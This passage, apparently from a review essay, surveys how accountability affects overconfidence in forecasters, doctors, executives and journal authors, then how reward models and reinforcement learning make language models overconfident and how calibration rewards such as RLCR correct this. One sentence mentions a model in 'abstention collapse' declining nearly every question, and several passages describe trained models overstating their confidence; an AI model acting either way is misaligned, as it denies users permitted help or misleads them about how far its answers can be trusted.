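| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

(Some of the gaps differ from the subtraction because of rounding.) Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence, and the effect had not faded by the end of the year. Working in teams mainly made people more accurate. Its effect on overconfidence was smaller, and without training it could be due to chance. The teams were also unusual. Their members were strangers who never met and did nothing together except forecast, so they had little reason to keep the peace by agreeing.

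Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that performance improved with training, teams and tracking, which placed the best forecasters together in elite teams. The effect of tracking is harder to interpret than the other two, because elite team members would presumably have done well anyway. Moore and colleagues excluded these "superforecasters" from their analysis, so selecting the best forecasters does not explain the good calibration in the table.

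The forecasters were most overconfident when they claimed certainty. They gave 100% to their preferred answer in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in 84% of those, whereas when they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. The Brier score may have contributed, because it penalises this exaggeration lightly. If a claim has an 84% chance of being true, saying 100% instead of 84% worsens the expected score by only 0.16², or about 0.03 points. Forecasts of 100% were especially unreliable early in the life of a question, and Moore and colleagues compare them to a batter swinging for a home run. A leaderboard may encourage such gambles, because a forecaster who wants to come first, and not just have a good average, needs to stand out from hundreds of others who have read the same news.

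The same people underrated their expertise relative to others. In the second year, they placed themselves in one of five equal bands of expertise among people answering the same question. Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. They also slightly overestimated their chance of being right. Moore and Healy's theory predicts this combination for hard questions.

### Was it the scoring or the people?

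Even the untrained people who worked alone were only 4.3 points overconfident, compared with an average of about nine in a review of earlier studies. The scoring may not be the reason, because these volunteers were unusual. About 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate, they had completed about two hours of tests and exercises before they could start, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. People who dislike having their predictions checked would also probably not sign up.

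The first three years had no unscored group. In the fourth year, some forecasters received no feedback on their methods or results, and their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.41, against 0.28 on comparable questions for forecasters accountable for results. However, the researchers had not assigned people to the no-feedback group at random, but had recruited them through press coverage, with fewer entry requirements. These forecasters also had no training, although training made no clear difference to the accuracy of the average forecast among those accountable for results. Scoring may well explain some of the gap, but it is impossible to say how much.

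In 2005, Tetlock reported that political experts he had followed for many years, without the regular feedback that the tournament provided, were about 12 points overconfident. The figure was over 20 for experts predicting the distant future in their own field, but only about three for people predicting the near future outside their own field, which is close to what the tournament achieved with its leaderboards. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and its forecasters were not specialists either, so the choice of questions and people, rather than scoring, could explain much of its success.

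If regular scores taught people to be calibrated, calibration should have improved with practice, but Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between forecasters with one, two and three years of experience. Expecting a score might have made everyone careful from the first day, leaving little room to improve, but the results would look the same if the forecasters were already careful people. The effect of training on overconfidence is the clearest because the researchers assigned the training at random, but training gives people information and advice and is not a sanction.

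### Whether larger stakes are enough

The tournament paid forecasters $150 or $250 a year for staying to the end and making at least 25 forecasts, regardless of their accuracy. Large payments for accuracy are therefore not necessary for good calibration, at least among enthusiasts. The tournament does not show whether such payments would be enough to produce good calibration in other people.

The theory of scoring rules gives a reason to doubt that higher stakes alone reduce overconfidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure of claims that turn out to be true only 70% of the time. If her payment is based on the Brier score, she expects to earn the most by saying 90%, and that remains so if the payment is a hundred times as large. Raising the stakes means it costs her more to say something she doesn't believe, but it can correct the belief only if it makes her look harder at the evidence and doing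 so reveals the mistake.

Large payments can also reduce the overconfidence an experimenter measures without changing what people believe. A forecaster who dislikes risk will move her report towards 50%, because this narrows the gap between what she earns when right and what she earns when wrong. If her share of a large prize is 1 minus her Brier score, and her enjoyment of the money grows with its square root, she does best by reporting about 83% when she believes 90%.

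*Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a blog post, describes an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which groups voted on whether a test or a lottery should decide who received a $10 reward. A group that is overconfident about its test results will vote for the test too often. People were overconfident when the task was easy and familiar, and underconfident when it was unfamiliar. This difference was significant when the $10 was real, and weak when participants only imagined it. The post cites this as evidence that money moderates people's beliefs, which seems partly right. But on the unfamiliar task, the money moved them past the correct answer and into underconfidence, and people tend to underrate themselves against others on hard tasks anyway.

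Tetlock and colleagues note that people have become more overconfident when told a judgement is more important, and less overconfident when they had to justify it. In Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiment, expecting to explain their method improved people's calibration more than a cash bonus for good results did. These comparisons involve modest sums and the kind of small tasks given to students, and someone with a year's salary at risk might behave differently. Outside the laboratory, however, large stakes often reward confidence. Moore and colleagues observe that their forecasters had less to gain from bold claims than experts who appear in the media and sell books. A pundit might well accept a heavy penalty for being wrong if sounding certain gets her invited back.

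## Field studies: weather forecasters, doctors, executives and peer-reviewed authors

Unlike pundits, weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every working day and attach a number to it, and by the next day anyone can see whether it rained. If a track record restrains overconfidence anywhere, it should do so here. Researchers have also studied the sanctions that courts and scientific journals impose. This field evidence involves real careers and real money, but it is harder to interpret than the experiments because nobody randomly assigns people to become weather forecasters or companies to be sued.

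### Rain, bridge hands and pneumonia

The US National Weather Service began adding probabilities to its rain forecasts nationwide in 1965, after several years of trials. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, mention some initial resistance from forecasters and the public. A forecast of 30% means a 30% chance of at least a hundredth of an inch of rain, normally at the official gauge, which is definite enough to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine and experimental forecasts that forecasters can give probabilities for precipitation and temperature that are reliable, the meteorologists' word for calibrated.

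Temperature is a useful test of whether this skill carries over to other questions, because the public forecasts gave no probabilities for it. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) had two experienced forecasters in Denver give two ranges for each coming high or low temperature between August 1972 and March 1973, one that they thought had a 50% chance of containing it and a wider one with a 75% chance. The 132 narrower ranges contained the temperature 45% of the time and the wider ones 73% of the time, and both shortfalls are small enough to be chance. However, the study had only two forecasters, who had received long written instructions and encouragement to practise. The width of a range was also not strongly related to the size of the error, so the forecasters may not have been very good at telling predictable days from unpredictable ones.

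Another of the experiments showed a clearer limit to their skill. In St Louis, 14 forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The figure for the area must be at least as high as the figure for any one gauge, and it should usually be higher. In 685 of 770 forecasts it was equal to the highest figure for a single gauge, and in 59 it was lower. Rounding could explain some of the ties, because forecasters had to answer mostly in steps of ten points, but not the lower figures. These forecasters estimated the chance of rain at a point every day but seldom for a whole area. Practice may have taught them to answer a particular question more than to handle probabilities in general, though the Denver results suggest otherwise.

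Bridge players get feedback even faster. A pair bids to win a number of tricks, loses points if it wins fewer, and can miss a bonus if it bids too low, so the rules penalise both overconfidence and underconfidence within minutes. Gideon Keren reported in 1987 that expert players were almost perfectly calibrated in estimating the chance that a bid would succeed, while amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs play under the same rules, so the penalty alone is evidently not enough to make players well calibrated. The experts had presumably played many more hands, but they may also have become experts partly because they were good at judging their chances.

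Doctors judge probabilities just as often, but less accurately. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead observed doctors at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, even though they had much of the knowledge they needed to judge it. They were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should count, and they seemed to make correct use of the base rate, which is how common the disease is among such patients.

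Poor feedback might explain this, since a patient who goes home with a cough and recovers seldom comes back to say so. Incentives might also explain it, since missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and a doctor who wants to play safe may raise her estimate. But she can order the X-ray without doing that. If a missed case does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary X-ray, the X-ray is worthwhile whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 10%, so she could honestly say 15% and still order one.

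### Finance chiefs who keep missing

In a quarterly survey run from Duke University, finance chiefs predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the following year. They also give a low figure that they think the return has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 10% chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% range. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analysed 14,800 of these forecasts by more than 2,800 people. The table compares the finance chiefs with the forecasters in Denver.

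| Forecasters | Quantity | Stated chance | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, 1972–73 | Next high or low temperature | 50% | 45% |
| Weather forecasters, 1972–73 | Next high or low temperature | 75% | 73% |
| Finance chiefs, 2001 to mid-2011 | Stock market return over a year | 80% | 37% |
| Finance chiefs, mid-2011 to 2017 | Stock market return over a year | 80% | 24% |

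The finance chiefs predicted a return of 5.0% on average, and the average return was also 5.0%, so they were not too optimistic. But their ranges were too narrow, an error called overprecision. The ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of one-year returns since 1950 runs from a loss of 12.5% to a gain of 28.1%, a width of 40.6 points. Only 3.5% of their ranges were that wide.

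The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Everybody was predicting the same index, so the success rates in the table depend on fewer than twenty separate years. In the survey from early 2008, for example, none of the 280 ranges contained the following year's return, a loss of 47.2%. Still, the low success rates are mainly due to narrow ranges rather than bad luck. One-year returns have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, even a perfectly placed 14.3-point range should contain the return only about a third of the time. Over the whole period, the finance chiefs' ranges contained it 31.5% of the time.

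Many finance chiefs answered repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could compare 4,643 forecasts with those the same people had made a year earlier. The new range was about 2.0 points (16%) wider if the return had fallen outside the earlier range, and about 5.6 points narrower if it had fallen inside. People tended to correct the side on which they had missed, so someone surprised by a crash mostly lowered the bottom of the range. They also learned less from each miss, widening their ranges by 3.0 points after the first but not at all by the ninth. The quarter of finance chiefs with the best initial calibration widened their ranges by 23.7% after a miss, and the quarter with the worst by only 3.2%.

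Even the 2.0 points may overstate what they learned. A range that happens to be narrower than a person's usual range is more likely to miss, and her next one will probably be wider even if she ignores the result. This effect, regression to the mean, would also make ranges narrower after a success.

Boutros and colleagues explain the slow learning with a model in which people update their beliefs rationally but start out too sure of them. Someone who gives a narrow range believes the market seldom moves far. If she holds that belief firmly, she will treat a crash as a freak event and hardly change her mind. So the people who most need to learn from a miss are the least likely to. Like speakers who have talked themselves into certainty, they have little reason to fear a penalty for being wrong.

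### Feedback, repetition or incentives

The simplest explanation for the gap between the two professions is that weather forecasters get more feedback. A forecaster gets several results a week, whereas a finance chief gets only one independent result a year. But the finance chiefs' errors are so large that a few results should reveal them. A calibrated person would miss three independent 80% ranges in a row less than 1% of the time, and anyone can look up the whole history of the stock market. The ninth miss shows that repetition is not enough either.

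Incentives probably matter, since giving good probabilities is part of a weather forecaster's job, and meteorologists were using the Brier score long before most other professions knew of it. A finance chief presumably loses nothing by giving a poor range in a survey, but carelessness may not fully explain the poor ranges. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, found that executives who were miscalibrated about the stock market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms' prospects, where mistakes are expensive. Firms' own results may be easier to explain away, because a manager can blame a bad year on a supplier or a strike.

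Comparing professions cannot show how much each of these matters. Weather forecasters differ from finance chiefs in their training and in what they predict, and they also receive computer-generated guidance before forecasting. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, as they did with training and teams in the forecasting tournament. Following the same finance chiefs over time removes the differences between professions, but researchers would still have no comparison group that never learned the results.

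### Lawsuits against confident chief executives

Shareholders can also sue overconfident executives. In an American securities class action, shareholders jointly sue a company because a false statement, or its silence about bad news, cost them money. They have to show that the speaker misled the market intentionally or recklessly, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A chief executive who sincerely believes that next year's profits will cover this year's losses could still be reckless if he promises this without checking.

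Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, studied 1,375 such suits between 1996 and 2012. They judged whether chief executives were overconfident from their use of share options, which allow the holder to buy shares at a fixed price. Because a chief executive's career already depends on the company, a cautious one will cash in the options once the shares are worth far more than the fixed price, and invest the money elsewhere. The researchers classed a chief executive as overconfident if, on at least two occasions, he still held options on shares worth at least 67% more than the fixed price.

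Companies whose chief executives were not overconfident had a 4.5% chance of facing a suit in any one year. An overconfident chief executive raised that chance by 1.54 percentage points, or about a third, after adjustment for the company's size, industry, share performance and other characteristics. Overconfidence among other senior executives also raised the risk, but among junior executives it made no clear difference. Suits against companies with overconfident leaders were about as likely to succeed as other suits, which suggests that lawyers were not simply targeting executives who talk a lot.

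The weak point is the measure of overconfidence, which is based on share options. A chief executive who inflates the share price with false claims makes his options more valuable, so the statements that later lead to the suit may also make him look overconfident. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried other measures. They found similar results for executives whom newspapers described as confident or optimistic, and for executives who bought their own company's shares and then lost money on them. This makes it less likely that inflated share prices explain the result. However, the measures based on options and on share purchases were almost uncorrelated (0.002). The researchers suggest that the two capture different aspects of overconfidence, but neither seems to be a good measure of the trait as a whole.

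Overconfidence among chief executives was associated with a higher risk of a first suit but had no clear association with a second, which suggests that they become more careful after being sued. The result was much the same among those who stayed for at least two, three or four years after the first suit, so dismissals do not seem to explain it. But the main data included fewer than 200 second suits, and an effect can easily go undetected in a sample that small.

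They also found that chief executives looked less overconfident after a first lawsuit, judging by the stock options they still held. This may be partly because a lawsuit usually accompanies a fall in the share price, which makes those options less valuable whatever the executive believes. The researchers therefore looked separately at companies whose shares had not lost value in the following years. When they considered all lawsuits instead of just first ones, they found no clear reduction in confidence.

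Companies also changed whom they hired. About 30% of chief executives hired after a suit were overconfident by the options measure, compared with about 67% of the whole sample. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because new chief executives have had little time to build up valuable options. But even among new chief executives, those who replaced someone who had faced a suit were less likely to be overconfident. Liability can therefore make a company more cautious even if nobody in it learns anything, because the board chooses a less overconfident chief executive.

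### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act: liability or a better board?

In 2002, after a series of corporate scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act and new stock exchange rules required companies to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee with no executives on it. The Act also required chief executives to sign off the accounts personally and increased the penalties for fraud. Some companies already had independent boards, so researchers could compare them with companies that had to change theirs.

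In their study of lawsuits, Banerjee and colleagues found that before the act, having an overconfident chief executive raised the yearly risk of a suit by 2.4 percentage points at companies that would have to change their boards. After the act, it raised the risk by only 0.3 points. The effect changed little at companies that already complied. An earlier article, *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015), found a similar pattern in business decisions. After the act, overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk and paid larger dividends. Their acquisitions turned out better, and their companies' operating performance and market value improved. None of these changes occurred at companies that had complied before the act.

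The 2015 article attributes these improvements to independent directors. Personal certification and heavier penalties applied to nearly everyone, so if fear of punishment had been the main cause, overconfident chief executives at the compliant companies should have changed too. This argument is reasonable for the business decisions but weaker for the lawsuits. Before the act, overconfident chief executives at compliant companies did not face more suits than other chief executives, so the new penalties had no extra risk to remove, though they might have helped if there had been any.

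The comparison also assumes that the two groups of companies would otherwise have developed in the same way. The act came soon after technology shares collapsed in 2000, which might have made overconfident executives more cautious, particularly at companies with weak boards. The lawsuit results remained similar when the researchers left out technology companies, which makes that explanation less likely. However, companies that had avoided independent directors may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

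Independent directors, if they were the cause, resemble the audiences that Tetlock found helpful. A chief executive has to explain a plan to them before committing to it in public, without being sure they will agree. A lawsuit comes much later. In the suits that Banerjee and colleagues studied, the alleged deception lasted 652 days on average, and shareholders sued about three months after it ended.

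### When the threat of a lawsuit makes people too careful

Defensive medicine, in which liability is suspected of making doctors too careful, is hard to test for because nearly all patients can sue their doctors. The US Military Health System is an exception because active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their family members and retired personnel can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and anyone can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

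NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used the hospital records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 to estimate how immunity from lawsuits affects spending. Hospitals on and off military bases might differ in other ways, so they compared the cost difference for active-duty patients, who cannot sue over treatment on a base, with the difference for family members, who can sue in both places. Suppose that a typical stay costs $9,000 on a base and $10,000 elsewhere for active-duty patients, but $9,500 and $10,000 for family members. The $500 difference for family members must come from something other than immunity. Subtracting it from the $1,000 difference for active-duty patients leaves $500, or 5%, as the effect of immunity.

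The real estimate was also about 5%. The researchers got a similar result from the closure of several base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The effect was greatest in diagnosis, where patients who could not sue had 22% less testing. The researchers found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital, though NBER notes that this does not settle the question. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) calls the evidence on spending "suggestive".

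This is probably the best evidence in this section that liability changes what professionals do, because the law gives otherwise similar patients different rights to sue. The main assumption is that nothing else makes military hospitals treat active-duty patients differently from their families. The results may not apply everywhere. Active-duty patients are unusually healthy, and military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they may gain less from ordering tests than doctors who charge for each one.

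Frakes and Gruber measured treatment, so their results do not show whether doctors who fear a lawsuit are better calibrated. A doctor might be 95% sure that a patient has nothing seriously wrong, and be right 95% of the time, but still order a scan, which somebody else pays for, because she would be held responsible for the other 5%. She cannot avoid the risk by refusing to diagnose, the way a model in abstention collapse declines nearly every question, but she can order a test so that the responsibility does not rest on her judgment alone.

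A prosecution in Italy shows how hard it can be to decide whom to punish. On 31 March 2009, six scientists and an official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, met to discuss a series of small tremors near the city of L'Aquila. A few days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors argued that the seven had failed to warn residents properly, and a court convicted them all of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. In November 2014, Physics World reported, an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. He was the one who had played down the danger in public. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a page from the country's geophysics institute, INGV. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court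 also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction and that the proceedings had taken about five years.

The final outcome fits the checklist's requirement that claims be traceable to their speakers. But the scientists faced the threat of prison for years before their acquittal, and other experts who advise governments may remember that threat better than the appeal. One case is not enough to tell whether such experts have become more careful or just say less.

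### What peer review changes

Peer reviewers can object to an exaggerated claim before it is published. In this respect they resemble critic models, which developers use to find faults in other models' answers. In *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) compared the submitted and published versions of 446 reports on randomised medical trials, all published in 2015 in 28 journals that make their reviews public. Software counted the sentences in each discussion section that admitted a limitation of the study. It also counted hedges, which are words such as "may" and "suggest", and gave more weight to those that express more doubt.

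| Measure | Submitted version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences admitting a limitation, average | 2.48 | 3.87 |
| Reports admitting no limitation | 202 (45%) | 147 (33%) |
| Weighted hedging score per 100 words | 7.07 | 7.30 |

The published reports had 1.39 more sentences about limitations on average, an increase of 56%. Of the 202 reports that originally had none, 63 had at least one when published. However, the hedging score rose by only about 3%, so authors did not sound much less certain.

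Reviewers may still have objected to exaggeration. Keserlioglu and colleagues examined the two reports whose hedging had changed the most and found that authors had been asked to tone down some statements and make others less speculative. If such requests are common, average hedging could stay the same even though individual claims became more accurate. The software also counted hedges throughout the discussion, including in sentences that made no important claim. A better test would check whether the wording of each paper's main claims matched the evidence.

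Comparing each report with its own earlier version rules out many differences between authors and subjects, but the study had no comparison group of unreviewed reports. About six months typically passed between submission and publication, and some authors might have added limitations anyway after rereading their work. The comparison also can't separate the reviewers' influence from the editors'. After the researchers adjusted for the journal's standing, the size of its editorial team and whether the authors came from English-speaking countries, the increase in limitations was smaller, at 0.62 sentences, and no longer statistically significant. That figure is hard to interpret because these characteristics stay the same while a report is under review, so they could explain why some reports changed more than others, but not why reports changed at all.

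Steven Goodman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about limitations in 1994, in a study of manuscripts at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Their assessors did not know whether they were reading the version from before or after review, which reduces the risk of bias. They rated the reporting of limitations as poor in the submitted manuscripts, and it was among the things that improved most after review.

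Both studies leave out rejection, the most severe sanction, because they compare submitted and published versions of accepted papers. Review restrains overconfidence more than these figures suggest if journals reject the most exaggerated manuscripts, and less if they reject authors who are frank about weaknesses. Keserlioglu and colleagues suggest comparing accepted and rejected manuscripts to find out.

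Published papers still often fail to reflect their limitations in their conclusions. ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, read 300 biomedical papers from 2007 and found that 27% mentioned no limitation. Of those that did, 84% did not moderate their conclusions to reflect it. Only 5% of all the papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract, the part most people read. An author can therefore satisfy a reviewer by adding a paragraph about the small sample without changing the main claim. Tetlock and Mellers warned about this kind of ritual when people answer for their method.

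Authors may also know about more problems than they admit. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, questioned every contributor to ten of its papers, and they often acknowledged important weaknesses that they had left out of the article. Admitting a weakness is risky if it gives a reviewer a reason to reject the paper. Ter Riet and colleagues found that papers on industry-supported studies contained less hedging and fewer acknowledged limitations, even after adjusting for journal, sample size and quality, but they could not explain the difference.

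### Accepting a study before its results

Registered reports change this incentive. Reviewers assess the question and the planned method before the researchers collect their data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Researchers therefore have much less to gain from making a result look stronger than it is.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found reported support for the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers often choose to replicate results they doubt, but even among the registered reports of new studies the figure was only 50%.

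Such a large gap is hard to attribute to chance, but researchers choose whether to submit a registered report. Those who do may already be more careful, or may use the format for riskier ideas that would have failed more often anyway. A fairer test would assign similar studies at random to the two kinds of review. The comparison also cannot separate the format's effects from one another. Agreeing on a plan in advance makes it harder to search the data for a favourable result, and the promise of publication makes it less tempting to do so. That promise also means that negative results get published, which would lower the share of positive findings even if no author became less confident.

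## Training experiments: rewarding accurate confidence

Registered reports reduce the incentive to exaggerate by changing what a journal rewards. The developer of a language model can change incentives more directly, because it sets the reward for every answer in training. The usual reward schemes give no credit for honest doubt, and some penalise it.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

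Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether the reward models used in preference training favour stated confidence regardless of answer quality. They attached a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to an identical copy. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad. Language models also stated high confidence more often after preference training than before. Training with a corrected reward model improved calibration, so this bias in the reward models was probably a cause of the overconfidence.

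Those models are old now, but newer reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others plain. A good reward model should give a plain wrong answer the lowest score, but all five scored it above a hedged wrong answer. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced the bias without retraining by finding the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to hedging and removing it.

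Reward models seem to be biased against doubt more than in favour of emphasis. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores. Training on such scores would teach a model to make statements without hedging, which is comparable to a confident manner in a person.

Models trained on checkable answers instead of human ratings are still overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%. Its overconfidence, measured only over groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification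 and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found little change from the same kind of training, but its models were already close to 100% confident before training.

Figures from Damani and colleagues help to explain the difference. After training for correct answers alone, their model was right on 63.0% of questions like those in its training, with an expected calibration error of 0.37. On unfamiliar tasks it was right 53.9% of the time, with an error of 0.46. In both cases accuracy and error add up to about 1, as they would if the model claimed near certainty for almost every answer. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrinks where training makes the model more accurate and grows where it does not. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so the model earned nothing extra for claiming certainty. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised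 training, in which a model imitates examples, matches its probabilities to frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning moves them towards whatever earns the most reward.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The training program checks the answer and gives the correctness-plus-Brier reward with k = 1, the largest weight at which a deliberate error never increases the reward. Four attempts at one question might turn out as follows.

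| Attempt | Correctness-only reward | RLCR reward | Difference from RLCR average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| Right, 60% confident | 1 | 0.84 | +0.61 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 0 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0 | −0.81 | −1.04 |

RLCR discourages the confident wrong answer about three times as strongly as the hesitant one.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older and slightly smaller model in the same family, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Then they tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. One comparison used a second model, trained separately to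 predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: right | Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

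RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But its calibration error of 0.03 makes the model look better at spotting its own mistakes than it was, because a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error. That model's Brier score would be 0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, measures discrimination more directly. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

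The result on unfamiliar tasks is more impressive in one way, because ordinary training had made calibration worse there and RLCR made it much better, but an error of 0.21 is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence the model gave to each different answer. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, so the model was still giving too much confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

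Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When the researchers gave the same instruction to the model trained only for correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

With training on mathematics instead, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training, and almost the same accuracy. A variant first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty had the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but it answered only 43.8% of them correctly, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

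### When the model never tries a low number

Other teams have had less success with RLCR. Ma and colleagues found that it improved calibration but noticeably reduced accuracy. They attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the reward, because in an overconfident model the changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence. Their finding is consistent with the proof that RLCR favours the most accurate answer, since the proof concerns the best possible outcome, which training may never reach. Ma and colleagues therefore reward the words of the reasoning only for correctness and the words that state the confidence only for calibration. Across five sets of mathematics problems, their version was 4.3% more accurate than RLCR, and its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model.

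A second difficulty is that training can reduce calibration error without improving discrimination, a model's ability to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three recent models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% of the models' answers came with a confidence below 50%. When they applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, its calibration error fell but its AUROC, which measures discrimination, did not improve. The model had moved between a few high confidence values without learning which answers were more likely to be correct. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

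Penalizing overconfidence has little effect when a model rarely expresses lower confidence, because training can reinforce only what the model produces. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some question, and always states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. Saying 30% gives a Brier reward that is 0.42 higher on average. If the model says 30% half the time, training pushes it towards that answer about 25 times as strongly as if it said 30% once in a hundred attempts, even though the penalty for overconfidence is the same in both cases.

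Wang and colleagues deal with this by having the model imitate a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 answers to each question and label each answer with a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the success rate is 60%, right answers get a label of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The model learns from the labels on all the answers but imitates the reasoning of only the right ones. Over 16 sets of questions, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for RLCR and four other methods, and accuracy stayed about the same. The damage Damani and colleagues saw from their own warm-up is therefore probably avoidable.

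### A betting game

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; sometimes cited under Stangel, first author of the original version) treats confidence as a bet. High confidence brings a larger reward if the answer is right and a much larger penalty if it is wrong. The reward is the log score, with confidence kept slightly away from 0 and 1. The log score would normally encourage deliberate errors, but here the model writes its answer first and training adjusts only the confidence, so the model can't improve its reward by changing the answer.

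Training Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, to express accurate confidence on TriviaQA's trivia questions reduced its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In the same test, two models trained with the corrections that Leng and colleagues devised for preference training had calibration errors of 0.326 and 0.361. Rewarding confidence according to whether answers were correct evidently worked much better here than correcting how a reward model scores confidence.

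The skill carried over to only some subjects. On medical exam questions the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on common-sense questions it rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. On the common-sense questions, the trained model was still better than before at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those for RLCR, which also trained the model to answer better.

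Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) apply the betting reward to clinical diagnosis in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. One part of their system proposes a diagnosis with a confidence out of 10, and another decides whether to order a further test or stop. An overconfident model could end the investigation too early, as well as mislead a reader.

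### Rewards that taught models to be wrong

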